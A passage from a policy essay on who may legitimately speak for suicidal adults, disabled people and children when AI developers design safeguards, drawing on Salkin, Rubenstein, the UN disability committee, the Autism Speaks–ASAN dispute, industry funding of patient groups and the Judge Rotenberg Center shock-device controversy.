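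For the last condition, Salkin's main example of a presumption comes from the way dominant groups assume that any member of a subordinated group can speak for the rest. This presumption would count against a developer that treated the opinion of one employee who had survived a suicide attempt as the opinion of survivors in general. A charity run mostly by outsiders faces a different presumption. Salkin holds that outsiders should not speak for a group without deferring to it if the group has historically lived under oppressive conditions and its oppressors defended those conditions by saying that its members could not govern themselves. Psychiatric patients fit this description well, since states have long confined them and overruled their decisions on the ground that they could not judge for themselves. Adults with suicidal thoughts are a wider group, and many have never seen a psychiatrist,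 but people doubt their judgement in the same way. An outsider can overcome the presumption only by getting the group's authorisation and staying in active conversation with its members.

So the developer should not present this charity as speaking for suicidal adults. Salkin admits that her conditions are difficult to meet, and perhaps no organisation meets them all for a group this scattered. But if the developer could consult only organisations that met them, it might have to decide alone, which is hardly better for users.

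Even if the developer asks the charity only for facts, relying on its testimony about what a group wants is one of the four actions. Salkin describes a researcher who spends years studying how tornadoes affect a neighbourhood, becomes well known for it, and gradually finds that audiences take her to speak for the residents. The same could easily happen to a helpline manager who attends enough meetings. Writing down which questions the charity is there to answer before the first meeting helps, as does inviting several organisations that disagree. Salkin points out that informal representation has no fixed number of seats, and a developer that has heard two charities contradict each other is less likely to assume that either speaks for the whole group.

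### What a spokesperson owes the group

If the charity takes the role anyway, Salkin thinks it acquires duties to the people it represents, because it can now affect how a powerful audience sees them. Someone who never wanted the role can sometimes reasonably refuse these duties, for instance when they would be unduly burdensome. A charity that accepted an invitation and kept attending the meetings would struggle to claim that it never wanted the role.

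The first set of duties, which Salkin calls "democracy within", concerns how the spokesperson treats the group. She should consult its members, tell them what she is doing, welcome their criticism and tolerate their dissent. She should also train possible successors, even if they may become her rivals, so that the group does not depend on her alone.

Salkin asks spokespeople to do their best to consult the group, but does not require them to consult a majority. Many victims of sexual assault never report it, for instance, so a spokesperson for them cannot know what share she has consulted. In Montgomery, the organisers of the bus boycott first consulted a few dozen community leaders as proxies for about 40,000 Black bus riders. King had hoped that 60% of riders would stay away on the first morning, and almost all of them did. Silence would have been much weaker evidence of their support,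 since people who are used to being ignored may not bother to object.

The helpline charity could consult former callers and peer-support groups before recommending a number that users cannot switch off, then publish what it recommended and why. King published the details of his closed-door talks with the city and the bus company. Otherwise, the boycotters might never have known the talks took place. A charity that signs a confidentiality agreement covering its own advice cannot publish that advice. Its callers then have no chance to complain about what it recommended on their behalf, and might learn of it only from a newspaper, as the public learned of the OpenAI council's objection to adult mode.

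The second set, "justice without", concerns what the spokesperson achieves. She should use her influence to reduce the group's oppression or marginalisation, which means considering what to ask for, which audiences to approach and whether she is the right person to approach them. Sometimes she should decline an invitation because accepting would show the hosts respect they do not deserve. The charity, for example, might refuse to let a developer use its name for a safeguard that the charity considers to be only for show.

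The two sets can conflict. For example, the developer might be releasing its model tomorrow and offer a much better crisis reply if the charity approves the whole package tonight. In a similar case that Salkin discusses, the city offers King a good deal that will lapse if he takes it back to the bus riders. Salkin favours consulting the riders even at the risk of losing the deal, though some would put ending injustice first. She reasons that people who are already at the mercy of others should not be at the mercy of their own spokesperson too. She relaxes the rule if the group has authorised the spokesperson or has other representatives, and in rare cases if the need is dire, for instance if the deal would protect people from ongoing violence, injury or death.

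That last exception could cover almost every case here, since anyone can describe almost any safeguard for suicidal users as life-saving. A sensible limit would let the charity approve a temporary measure in an emergency but require it to consult before the measure becomes permanent.

### Does the spokesperson have to be a member?

A spokesperson might do all this conscientiously and still do harm simply by being the one who speaks. In *The Problem of Speaking for Others*, the philosopher Linda Alcoff (1991) asks whether it is ever valid to speak for people who are unlike oneself or less privileged. She worries that a speaker's social position affects both what she says and how others hear it. When a psychiatrist tells a developer what suicidal patients want, the developer may learn something true about the patients, but may also become more convinced that patients need a psychiatrist to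 explain them. Alcoff does not conclude that privileged people should keep quiet, since that can mean abandoning those who need support. She wants speakers to examine why they feel entitled to speak and how their speaking affects the people they describe.

One response is to require descriptive representation, meaning that the spokesperson shares the relevant experience of the people she represents. This is partly why the UN prefers self-advocacy groups to charities run by other people. Such a spokesperson may understand things that outsiders miss, and the group may trust her more. Her presence also shows that members can speak for themselves. An outsider, by contrast, takes a place that a member could have had. Salkin cites the journalist George Monbiot's complaint that world leaders treat Bono as the voice of poor people and so do not ask poor people themselves.

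But someone can share a group's experience without being typical of the group. The Black southerners who founded the Southern Christian Leadership Conference, the civil rights organisation King led, worked mainly for voting rights and fair treatment in public places, and critics said they neglected sharecroppers who could barely afford a bus fare. Similarly, someone who has recovered from a suicidal crisis, holds a steady job and has time for advisory meetings may have little in common with a homeless man who is in crisis now.

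Insisting on members has costs as well. It puts the work on people who may already have enough to bear, and it can give outsiders an excuse to do nothing. Salkin describes five situations in which there is reason to allow, or even prefer, a spokesperson from outside:

- the forum excludes members of the group;
- the work would burden them unfairly;
- the audience is likely to believe an outsider more readily;
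- the group explicitly asks for an outsider;
- members would have to reveal something that could seriously harm them.

The last of these matters a good deal for suicidal adults, who may lose a job or a custody case if their history becomes known. A company that listens only to people who disclose a suicide attempt will miss everyone who has good reason not to. It could partly address this by taking evidence anonymously. In *The Problem of Speaking for Others Redux*, the anthropologist Don Kulick questions the pressure on people who write about disability to state their own connection to it, and explains why he and a co-author chose not to.

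Credibility is a weaker reason for choosing a spokesperson when the audience is the developer itself. A campaigner facing a prejudiced legislature may have to send a doctor to speak for patients, but a company that believes doctors more readily than patients can change that habit.

Some evidence also suggests that communities care about some things more than a shared identity. Montanaro has argued that these may include whether a representative communicates with them and gets results.

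### Power instead of representation

Rubenstein would judge large international NGOs by how they use power, and thinks the question of whether they represent people is mostly a distraction. People disagree endlessly about what counts as representing someone, and much of these organisations' work is something else, such as publishing research or pressing governments to keep their promises. They are also often second-best representatives, who should make room for better ones instead of trying to represent people as well as they can.

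Rubenstein's main example is a section of the Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 US law. The section required companies to show that their minerals either came from outside the Democratic Republic of Congo or did not contribute to the conflict there. Two Western advocacy organisations, Enough and Global Witness, helped to write it. Congolese and American critics had warned that mining companies would move elsewhere and leave tens of thousands of miners without work. Rubenstein judges that this largely happened, though Enough disagrees.

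By writing the text and, on Rubenstein's account, influencing who spoke at a public meeting about it, the two organisations helped to displace Congolese people who could have contested their version of events. She would count that as a misuse of power even if the law had turned out well. The organisations could answer a charge of representing the miners badly by saying that they only offered expert advice and never claimed to represent them, but this would not answer her charge.

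Oxfam's work on health insurance in Ghana is easier to defend. In 2011 Oxfam and three Ghanaian NGOs published a report attacking the national health insurance scheme. They estimated that coverage could be as low as 18% of the population, against an official figure of about 62%. The insurance authority responded angrily but later changed its method and arrived at a much lower estimate. The World Bank treated the report as Oxfam's and largely ignored the Ghanaian partners, so some displacement occurred here too. But officials and local groups could dispute the report in public, and nobody had to accept Oxfam's claims on trust.

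A charity that advises an AI company may not meet such resistance. If the company keeps the advice private, a self-advocacy group that would have objected never gets the chance. Under Rubenstein's approach, the charity would ask who is missing from the meeting and, where possible, give up its place or help the other group get one. She is also uneasy about power that an organisation holds but doesn't use. If a charity turns down an invitation because it is busy, and never asks why the developer thought one charity was enough, smaller groups must still keep on good terms with it to be heard.

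Montanaro would object to dropping the language of representation. She argues that if nobody regards these organisations as representatives, their obligations may shift from the people they say they are helping to their donors and members. Salkin's account also makes it harder for someone to excuse herself by saying she only gave advice, because an audience's actions can make her a representative whatever she says about herself. Rubenstein thinks a similar view, which makes the audience's perception decisive, is too hard on NGOs because it gives them no say in the standard by which others judge them.

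A developer can use both approaches. Salkin's test is the more useful guide to what the developer may say about an adviser, while Rubenstein's questions are better for noticing when one adviser has crowded out the rest. Her questions also apply to the developer, which has more power over users than any charity does and decides whom to invite.

### Evidence and consent

Much of the disagreement about unelected spokespersons is easier to handle once it is clear whether the spokesperson is describing a group or acting for it. The philosopher Thomas Fossen distinguishes these two senses of representation, portraying something as something and acting for someone. A helpline manager who reports that many callers hang up after ten minutes is portraying callers. The developer can check her report against call records, and whether it is true does not depend on who appointed her. If she then agrees,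 on the callers' behalf, to a helpline message that they cannot switch off, she is acting for them, and call records cannot show whether she had the right to do so.

For Salkin, authorisation matters most in the second case. An authorised spokesperson has more discretion over how she represents the group, and only she has the power to make concessions for it. When she makes a commitment in the group's name, she may sometimes justifiably criticise members who don't follow through. An unauthorised spokesperson can still appear to make concessions, which can do damage. In Atlanta in 1895, Booker T. Washington told a mixed audience that the wisest Black Americans considered agitation for social equality "the extremest folly". W. E. B. Du Bois complained that white opinion was only too willing to take Washington at his word and offer nothing more.

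A charity could do the same on a smaller scale. If it tells a developer that suicidal adults do not mind automatic alerts to their relatives, a self-advocacy group that objects must first argue against what looks like an agreement.

Developers can reduce the need for others to consent on users' behalf by leaving more decisions to them. OpenAI's trusted contact feature asks each adult whether she wants one, so no charity has to agree for her. But someone still has to set the default before she chooses, and she cannot change a root rule. Some people also cannot authorise anyone to speak for them.

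Experts often treat their evidence about a group as if it were the group's consent, without noticing. Salkin does not consider expertise suspect in itself. An expert may know things that the people she represents do not, and relying on that knowledge need not make the relationship unequal. But the presumption that representatives should defer to the group applies to experts too, even on matters within their own field, when the group's oppressors called its members incapable of governing themselves. This makes sense because the people who confined psychiatric patients were often experts themselves.

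Deference to patients makes more sense as a limit on what an expert may say or accept in their name than as a right to veto research findings. A psychiatrist who believes that alerts to relatives prevent deaths can show a developer her evidence without anyone's permission, but she should check with the patients before telling the developer that they would accept the alerts.

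## Should self-advocacy groups outrank the charities that serve the same people?

The disability movement's formal answer is mostly yes. The UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities obliges governments to consult disabled people through their "representative organizations" but does not define the term. The Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, the expert body that monitors the treaty, defined it in *General comment No. 7* (2018). To qualify, an organisation must be led, directed and governed by disabled people, who must also make up a clear majority of its members, so a charity with one disabled trustee does not qualify, however large its budget or expert its staff.

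### The argument for priority

The Committee gives a historical reason for drawing the line there. Before the convention, it writes, decision-makers dismissed disabled people's views and listened to third parties such as organisations "for" them. It also sees a conflict of interest, because an organisation that provides services or campaigns on other people's behalf may put its own purposes ahead of their rights.

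This kind of conflict of interest can arise without dishonesty. Suppose a charity runs residential homes and some residents want flats of their own. Staff may sincerely believe that those residents would be unsafe, but the charity loses income whenever someone leaves, and it is hard for anyone inside the charity to tell how much that influences the staff's belief. A helpline charity's bias towards helplines is a milder version of the same problem. The Committee writes only that such a conflict "may" result. It also wants governments to have ways of exposing conflicts of interest among the representatives of disabled people's own organisations.

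On issues that directly concern disabled people, public authorities should give "due consideration and priority" to the views of qualifying organisations. They should consult early enough for those views to influence the final product, and allow realistic time, since many of these organisations depend on volunteers. Afterwards they have to report the outcome and explain, in an understandable format, how they considered the organisations' views and why they decided as they did.

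That last duty would be the biggest change for an AI company. OpenAI has announced no such duty towards its well-being council. If a company published even one page explaining why a helpline message cannot be switched off, with the objections it had heard and its answers to them, a self-advocacy group would have reasoning it could dispute.

The Committee also reads "issues relating to persons with disabilities" very broadly, to include general laws that affect disabled people only indirectly. In a dispute, the authority has to prove that a measure would not affect them disproportionately before it can skip the consultation. By that standard, a developer would have to consult on much more than crisis replies. A new cap on conversation length, for instance, might hardly bother most users but cut off someone who types slowly with a switch and drafts all her letters in ChatGPT. No company could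 consult on every setting, but it could at least ask whether each change would affect disabled users more than others.

### Whom the rule binds

The convention binds the states that have ratified it, including the United Kingdom, which did so in 2009. The United States, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, has signed but not ratified it, so the US government has no duties under it. A general comment is weaker than the treaty because it is the monitoring body's interpretation, which a government can dispute.

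It places no direct duty on companies. The Committee asks governments to set up ways of requesting that other bodies consult disabled people's organisations, and to stop third parties such as service providers from interfering with consultation. So the British government ought to consult British disabled people's organisations before it writes rules for chatbots, but OpenAI need not consult anyone when it revises its *Model Spec*.

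A developer could voluntarily adopt only part of the rule. The Committee wants remedies for organisations that a government has failed to consult, including suspending the procedure, sending it back to an earlier stage, and quashing the decision. No court will quash a company's behaviour policy, as it could a regulation, because the company didn't consult a patients' group, so people would have to trust a company that promises priority to keep its word.

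The rule may also be a poor fit for some adults in a suicidal crisis. The Committee counts people with "actual or perceived psychosocial impairments" as disabled, which covers many people with depression or psychosis. But a man who starts thinking about suicide after his business fails may not consider himself disabled, and might be surprised that an organisation of psychiatric patients has priority in speaking for him.

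### Autism Speaks and the Autistic Self Advocacy Network

The longest-running fight over this kind of priority is probably the one about autism in the United States. The grandparents of an autistic boy founded Autism Speaks, a large charity, in 2005. The Autistic Self Advocacy Network (ASAN), which autistic people founded a year later and still run, was among the charity's critics from about 2007. Disability Scoop's *Noted Self-Advocate Cuts Ties With Autism Speaks* summarises self-advocates' two main objections: autistic people had hardly any place in the charity's leadership, and the charity described autism as an epidemic in need of a cure.

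John Elder Robison, an autistic author, tried to change Autism Speaks from the inside, volunteering on the boards that reviewed scientific and treatment proposals for funding. In November 2013 the charity's co-founder Suzanne Wright published an essay that called autism a national emergency and described families living "in despair" and "in fear of the future". Robison resigned that week. He told Disability Scoop that he would never have said such things, and that the charity had lately "politely ignored" his suggestions. Other autistic people had criticised him all along for working with Autism Speaks, and after the essay they directed much of their anger at him. He was sorry to leave because Autism Speaks could raise far more money than any other autism group.

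ASAN's president, Ari Ne'eman, said that Robison had been the only autistic person affiliated with the charity's leadership, and that his departure showed it was "not an organization capable of reform". Robison's position was impossible because he had no power over what the leaders said, but his presence made them look inclusive and he took the blame for their words. An AI company that appoints one suicide attempt survivor to an advisory council of clinicians would put that person in much the same position.

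In December 2015 Autism Speaks appointed two autistic people, Stephen Shore and Valerie Paradiz, to its board of directors. This mattered because directors, unlike advisers, can vote, but ASAN continued to oppose the charity. The two directors could still be outvoted, and the charity fell far short of the UN definition, which would have required autistic people to govern it.

Then on 17 April 2025 both organisations signed the same statement, published by the Autism Society of America (2025). Federal officials were describing autism as a preventable epidemic, and the government was proposing to cut services. The signatories said that vaccines do not cause autism, that autistic people deserve respect and support, and that policy should rest on evidence. They also objected to calling autism an "epidemic". Self-advocates had spent years criticising Autism Speaks for using that word.

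Ne'eman's verdict on the charity now looks too strong, but it is much harder to say what changed the charity. The autistic directors may have, or the outside critics, or perhaps the two sides just had a common opponent that spring. The Autism Society of America's text also asks policymakers to work with autistic people, families, researchers, clinicians and disability organisations, without putting any of them first. This does not show that ASAN gave up its claim to priority, because joint statements leave out whatever the signatories still dispute.

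If ASAN and Autism Speaks both say that a chatbot should not link autism to vaccines, a developer doesn't need to decide which group ranks higher, and agreement between old opponents is better evidence than either could supply alone. Rank matters when they disagree, as they might well do over whether a chatbot should help an autistic teenager practise eye contact or tell her that she doesn't need to.

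### The English groups' demand

In England, disabled people's organisations have asked for something tougher than the UN rule. In November 2024 a coalition called DPO Forum England wrote to NCVO and ACEVO, the two charity-sector bodies coordinating a new agreement between the government and civil society. Disability Rights UK (2024) published the letter, which was signed by its development manager for disabled people's organisations. The coalition wants public bodies to prioritise groups led by the people they serve, both in funding and from the first stages of consultation. It also wants them to "deprioritise" disability charities that disabled people do not lead, and to redirect the money.

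The coalition calls these charities "actively harmful". It says they borrow the movement's language about empowerment, keep their access to ministers to themselves, take most of the money, and earn a living by talking about other people's oppression. Under its test, a group qualifies as a disabled people's organisation if disabled people hold at least 75% of its board seats and about half of its staff and volunteer posts. This is easier to check than the UN's requirement that disabled people make up a "clear majority" of members, but it measures who runs the organisation rather than who belongs to it.

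Disability Rights UK supports the complaint about money with figures for the year to March 2023. Nine charities not led by disabled people held 1,457 government contracts worth about £460 million, or roughly £51 million per charity. Ninety disabled people's organisations held 148 contracts worth about £12.5 million, or roughly £139,000 per organisation.

The gap is large, but it does not measure influence directly, because government contracts mostly pay for services. A charity that runs care homes across the country will have a large turnover even if it has no influence on ministers. The coalition also does not explain how it chose the nine charities, and if they are the largest, the comparison exaggerates the typical difference. Still, an organisation with £51 million in contracts can afford a policy team, while one with £139,000 may have no one free to read a developer's draft.

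The coalition also has a stake, because its members would receive the money it wants redirected. Its argument may still be right, but the conflict-of-interest argument that the disability movement uses against service charities applies to some extent to the movement's own demand.

The demand also goes beyond the general comment. The Committee puts disabled people's organisations first, but it says that all civil society organisations have a role in monitoring the convention. Hearing disabled people's organisations first doesn't rule out listening carefully to other groups afterwards, and ranking those groups lower could mean losing what they know.

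### What the charities can offer

The charities know a good deal. A national helpline may take more calls in a week than a self-advocacy group has members. If a developer changes the way ChatGPT introduces a helpline number, the helpline can see the effect in its call data within days. It also employs clinicians and paid staff who can respond to a forty-page draft within a week, while the members of a volunteer group may have jobs, poor health and nobody to cover for them.

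Charities can also argue that their users hold a wider range of views than a campaign's members do. People join a campaign because they agree with it, but they ring a helpline because they need help. The callers include people who dislike activism, have never heard of the disability movement or would reject its ideas if they had. The definitions of a qualifying organisation narrow the range of views further. The English coalition requires a commitment to the social model of disability, which holds that barriers in society, rather than people's own bodies or minds, disable them. Someone whose chronic pain is the worst thing in her life, and who wants a cure more than a ramp, may not feel that this describes her. The Committee similarly expects organisations to be committed to the convention's principles, which strongly favour personal autonomy. A group made up entirely of former patients who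 believe that compulsory treatment saved their lives could find it hard to qualify.

I think this last point is the charities' best argument, because it casts doubt on the idea that self-advocacy groups include everyone the charities leave out. But it is a stronger reason to hear from the callers than from the charity, whose policy on chatbots the callers never endorsed. A developer can partly measure how well any group matches the people it speaks for.

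The charities' other advantages are real but less decisive than they look. A company can use call records and clinical knowledge as evidence without giving the charity a higher rank. Staff time is mostly a matter of money, so if a self-advocacy group cannot answer by Friday, the company can pay for someone's time and wait until the end of the month. If it always goes to whoever answers fastest, it will keep hearing from the organisations that already have the contracts.

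### Whose money pays the spokesperson

Paying people for their time creates a new difficulty, though, because the company is then funding the people who are supposed to criticise it. The same problem has existed in medicine for decades, because drug companies fund patient organisations that then comment on the companies' drugs.

Industry funding of patient organisations is common. *Financial relationships between patient and consumer representatives and the health industry*, a systematic review, found that a median of 75% of patient and consumer organisations reported industry funding in website surveys. In the United Kingdom, drug companies gave over £57 million to 508 patient organisations between 2012 and 2016, with the annual sum more than doubling, according to figures cited in *Under-reported relationship*. But *Patient organizations involvement in healthcare*, a literature review,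 found that most were not financially dependent on industry, although a few in the UK relied on it heavily.

People who represent patients can have ties to industry even when they have the illness themselves. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) puts a patient representative and a consumer representative on the committees that advise it about new drugs. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) examined 234 of these committees' voting meetings between 2013 and 2022. The researchers searched for each representative's links to advocacy organisations, then checked whether a drug company had given money to those organisations in the same year. At 38% of the meetings, at least one of the two representatives was active in an organisation with drug company funding. At nearly 11%, the funding came from the company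 whose drug was under review. These are probably underestimates, because the researchers counted an organisation as having no drug company funding whenever they could not identify its donors.

Kanter and Mankowitz did not test whether the ties affected anyone's vote. Other researchers have looked at what funded groups say. *Commercial influences on patient and public involvement* describes four studies of controversial issues in which industry-funded groups generally supported their sponsors' interests. Money could be changing the groups' opinions, or companies could be funding groups that already agree with them. Even in the second case, the funding can make the sponsors' view the most widely heard, which is a problem for a developer looking for honest advice.

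The usual remedy is disclosure, which has worked rather badly. Lexchin (2025), in *Information About Canadian Patient Groups' Conflicts of Interest and Industry Funding*, compared what Canadian patient groups declared to a government-funded agency with the groups' websites and drug companies' disclosures. The three sources were so incomplete and inconsistent that he could not draw firm conclusions. Kanter and Mankowitz point out that the section where such ties belong takes up about 2% of the FDA's disclosure form, which never explicitly mentions links to organisations.

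### OpenAI and the child-safety groups

AI companies have begun to fund advocacy too, and the clearest case so far involves children. In 2025 OpenAI's lobbyists opposed a California bill on chatbots and children that the advocacy group Common Sense Media had co-sponsored, and the governor vetoed it. OpenAI and Common Sense Media then prepared rival ballot measures (KQED, *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*), which they merged in January 2026 into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act.

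The Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition asked child-safety organisations to endorse its proposals, and several did so without realising that OpenAI was behind it. Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI*, which relays an investigation by the *San Francisco Standard*, says that the coalition's messages and website did not mention OpenAI, and that the *Standard* described the coalition as "entirely funded" by the company. One nonprofit leader spoke of "a very grimy feeling". At least two organisations withdrew their support, according to Wilkins in *Nonprofit Research Groups Disturbed*. OpenAI had not replied to Gizmodo's questions when the article appeared.

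OpenAI clearly sponsored the coalition. OpenAI's *Statement of Members* (2026), a campaign-finance form that the company signed on 22 January, gives the coalition's official name, which includes the words "sponsored by OpenAI". The amount is less certain. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI pledged $10 million to promote the act, but it is unclear how much of that reached the coalition. The form also shows that OpenAI disclosed its role to the state of California, but hardly anyone who gets an email about protecting children will look up the sender in a campaign-finance database before replying.

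OpenAI can say in its defence that the measure had substance. The text, written by Common Sense Media (2026), would have required companies to check users' ages, banned advertising aimed at children and restricted simulated romance. Critics thought the protections too narrow. In March a coalition that included the privacy organisation EPIC (2026) asked OpenAI to withdraw the measure, arguing that it limited families' ability to sue and let the companies responsible for harm write their own rules. Josh Golin, who runs the children's advocacy group Fairplay, had declined to join OpenAI's coalition for a similar reason. People could reasonably disagree about the merits, but the endorsers had to weigh the proposals without knowing who had paid for the campaign, and a legislator who saw a long list of child-safety groups could easily have taken it for independent support.

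Funding from an AI company does not always stop a group from criticising it. In October 2026 Common Sense Media, which receives funding from OpenAI and other technology companies, called ChatGPT for Teens an "unacceptable risk" and urged OpenAI to restrict the chatbot to adults until it was safe. According to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026), the group's testers found that alerts to parents about suicide and self-harm did not work as intended. OpenAI replied that much of the testing might have taken place before the parental controls were fully active. Whoever is right, a group afraid of losing its grant would probably not have published the report.

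The institute that Common Sense Media set up to test AI products lists Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation and Pinterest among its funders and claims complete editorial independence. Common Sense Media had earlier rated ChatGPT-5 "high risk" and Claude "moderate risk", according to Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the Goals of Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute*. Both makers have ties to funders on the list, so the ratings don't simply track funding. But they don't rule out a subtler effect, such as staff deciding not to start a report.

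Common Sense Media can risk annoying a donor because it has many others, but a small self-advocacy group often can't. A £100,000 grant would be a small expense for an AI company, but it would transform a group whose government contracts come to £139,000. The conflict of interest that the general comment attributes to charities could therefore become worse in self-advocacy groups once developers start offering them grants.

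Refusing to pay would be a mistake, because only people who can afford to work for nothing would then take part. The Committee sensibly advises governments to spread money evenly among organisations, cover running costs as well as projects, let each group set its own agenda, and pay the groups directly. I doubt that an AI company should pay them directly, because it sells a product to their members, which a government funder usually does not. If several companies paid into a fund that none of them controlled, it would be harder for any one of them to punish a bad review. Meeting fees worry me less, provided that the company publishes them and pays its critics the same as everyone else.

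### A veto, more weight or a first hearing?

"Priority" could mean that self-advocacy groups can block a decision, that their views count for more, or only that they speak first. The general comment does not support a veto. The Committee wants authorities to consult with "a sincere aim to reach a collective agreement" and to give the organisations' views due weight, but it proposes remedies only for cases where governments fail to consult. An authority can do what the Committee asks by consulting properly and, if it still disagrees, explaining why.

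A developer has further reasons not to grant a veto. Self-advocacy groups disagree with each other, so giving each one a veto would leave the company's existing default in place, however bad. The Committee itself says that even an umbrella body speaks only for its member organisations, on matters they have decided together, and cannot represent individual disabled people. A veto would let such a body overrule users who never joined. The power to approve or block a product would also be worth a great deal of money, giving companies a strong incentive to find a friendly group or fund a new one.

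Consulting self-advocacy groups first is not enough unless their views also carry extra weight. A company could easily meet a patients' group first as a courtesy and then do what the clinicians recommend. Going first still has some value, because people consulted before there is a draft can question what the safeguard is for, while those consulted later are mostly limited to commenting on the wording.

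The remaining option is to give self-advocacy groups more weight, which should depend on the question. Whether a helpline message leads more people to call is a factual question, so a charity's call records should count for more than a self-advocacy group's impressions, and a good trial should count for more than either. Whether an adult who has already seen the message five times should be able to turn it off depends partly on what she can fairly be made to put up with. On that question, the self-advocacy group's view should prevail by default unless the charity shows that switching the message off would cause serious harm. The group should not have to prove that seeing it again is unpleasant. A developer that sides with the charity anyway should publish its reasons and disclose any money it gives to either organisation.

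## Who speaks for children and for people who cannot easily speak for themselves?

Giving self-advocacy groups extra weight assumes that the people concerned can join one. An autistic man with almost no language cannot write a response to a developer's draft, and few eleven-year-olds run organisations. Parents usually speak for them, but parents disagree with one another, and some want things that the person they speak for would refuse.

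### The dispute over "profound autism"

In December 2021 the *Lancet* Commission on autism, a group of 32 researchers, clinicians and advocates, proposed the term "profound autism" for autistic people who need an adult available at all hours. Most have an IQ below 50, little or no language, or both. Doctors may be closer to using the term. Aucademy's *A Critical Response to The Lancet Commission on the Future of Care* (2026) cites a *Guardian* report from February that a formal diagnosis was being considered.

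Many supporters of the term "profound autism" are parents. One of them, writing in The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes a daughter who is often content and enjoys working on a farm, but also pulls her own hair and headbutts the wall. She will need round-the-clock care for life. The parent wants a separate diagnosis because more able autistic people overshadow those like her. The National Council on Severe Autism, an American group led by parents, campaigns for similar reasons. Some researchers like the term too. In The Transmitter's *First-of-its-kind commission defines 'profound autism,' issues recommendations*, the autism researcher Sven Bölte says it should make clearer who takes part in studies. That matters because a treatment tested only on autistic children who can talk may not help those who can't.

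The Autistic Self Advocacy Network (ASAN) opposes the label. In a comment to a US government advisory committee, it predicted that the label would further segregate autistic people from their communities, and called it a return to "functioning labels" under a new name. Kelly Israel, an ASAN policy analyst, told The Transmitter that the term seemed to put people "in a box", which undermined the Commission's own advice to fit care to the individual.

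The parents have a strong point that ASAN's side does not include people without words. Anyone who can write to a government committee differs from them in an important way, so a shared diagnosis is weaker evidence than it seems that one can speak for the other. Salkin accepts spokespersons from outside a group when the forum excludes its members, and a written consultation completely excludes people without words. But parents are outsiders too. An autistic adult who speaks may know how it feels when noise becomes unbearable or someone holds her down, while a parent has only seen it happen. Parents also need sleep, a job and a residential place that will accept their son, and a diagnosis that gives access to services may meet those needs before his.

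Part of the dispute is factual. If a country adopts the label, researchers can find out whether the people who receive it get more help or end up in more segregated housing. The Commission did not set out to answer the separate question of what people with the label want from their lives. Its chairs explain in Lord Lab's *Your questions about the Lancet Commission and ‘profound autism,’ answered* that self-advocates and parents sat on the panel, but that gathering life experience was not the main aim. They call that "a different project, though equally important". This is a fair description of a clinical research panel, but because the label may affect where people live, gathering their life experience should have come first.

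### Electric shocks at the Judge Rotenberg Center

The Judge Rotenberg Educational Center in Canton, Massachusetts, is a residential school for children and adults with developmental disabilities or severe behaviour problems. Some residents wear a device that lets staff give them an electric shock when they hurt themselves or attack someone. No other American facility is known to use such devices.

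The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has been trying since 2016 to ban electrical shock devices used for self-injurious or aggressive behaviour. It issued a final rule in 2020, after years of complaints from advocacy groups and some residents' relatives, according to SouthGATV's *FDA bans electrical shock devices used on people with developmental disabilities*. The FDA's *Banned Devices; Electrical Stimulation Devices for Self-Injurious or Aggressive Behavior* concludes that the devices carry an unreasonable and substantial risk of illness or injury that new labelling could not correct.

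The centre sued, and some parents and guardians joined the case. In July 2021 a federal appeals court overturned the ban. The judges accepted that the FDA could ban a device, but ruled that it could not ban one for a single purpose while allowing it for others, as Disability Scoop's *Court Won’t Reconsider FDA Ban On Shock Devices For Those With Disabilities* (2021) explains. ASAN urged the FDA to write a new rule that met the court's objection. In 2022 Congress gave the agency the power to ban a device for a particular use.

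The FDA proposed the ban again in March 2024. The new version covers only devices for self-injury and aggression, not those used to stop smoking, according to the Administration for Community Living (ACL), a federal disability agency. Officials planned to finalise the ban in October 2025 and then in May 2026, when Disability Scoop's *FDA May Finalize Ban On Shock Devices* (2026) reported that a decision could be imminent. The FDA missed that date too, so the shocks remained legal. PureSource News, citing a centre spokesperson, reported that 54 of the 347 residents were receiving them.

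Parents who defend the shocks argue that everything else failed, and they have often watched several other schools give up on their child. A teenager who punches his own eyes may go blind, and the alternative to shocks may be heavy sedation or much of the day in restraints. The centre's director, Glenda Crookes, concedes that a two-second shock is painful, but says staff need approval from the family and a judge before using the device. Massachusetts judges are supposed to decide what the resident would choose if he were competent, a standard lawyers call substituted judgment.

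On the other side, Owen Faris of the FDA listed possible harms including burns, depression and post-traumatic stress disorder, and said that many of the patients find it hard to speak out about their treatment, as RAPS's *FDA tries again to ban electroshock devices* reports. In National Disability Rights Network's *Comments on the Food and Drug Administration's Proposed Ban*, a coalition of disability organisations writes that family groups, as well as professionals and groups run by service users, have rejected the shocks for decades.

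The parents' evidence about their own children should be taken seriously, particularly on what happened at other schools. But families whose children did badly had more reason to leave the centre, so those who remain are likely to think better of it. Former residents who have spoken against the shocks are also a selected group, because only those with enough language could do so. Everywhere else in the country manages without the devices, and this may be the most useful fact. Some of those places may manage badly, but it is hard to believe that nearly everyone who can be treated only with shocks lives in one town in Massachusetts.

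### What supported decision-making can show

Supported decision-making is the disability movement's main alternative to having a parent, guardian or judge decide. The disabled person chooses supporters, who explain the options in a form she can use, help her compare them and help her communicate her choice, but she makes the decision. A guardian usually decides according to what he thinks is best for her. If her wishes remain unclear after serious efforts to learn them, the UN disability committee wants the decision to rest on the "best interpretation of will and preferences" instead of a judgment of her best interests. In its later general comment on consultation, the committee likewise sees relatives' organisations as helping disabled people to be heard rather than replacing them.

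When someone doesn't speak, her supporters may have to infer her preferences from what she reaches for, turns away from or returns to. Suppose her day centre wants to know whether she likes a tablet that reads messages aloud. Staff could offer it on some days and not others, vary who offers it, and have two people record her reactions independently. If both record that she keeps going back to the tablet, that is good evidence that she likes it, and better evidence than her mother's opinion or the manufacturer's.

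The method is much weaker for choices that the person can't try out. A resident who keeps pulling off a shock device shows that he hates it, but not whether he would put up with it to save his sight. Parents who defend the shocks would say that this is the real choice, and they may be right, but nobody else knows his answer, including the judge who has to imagine it. His resistance is the only direct evidence of what he wants, so only very strong reasons should outweigh it.

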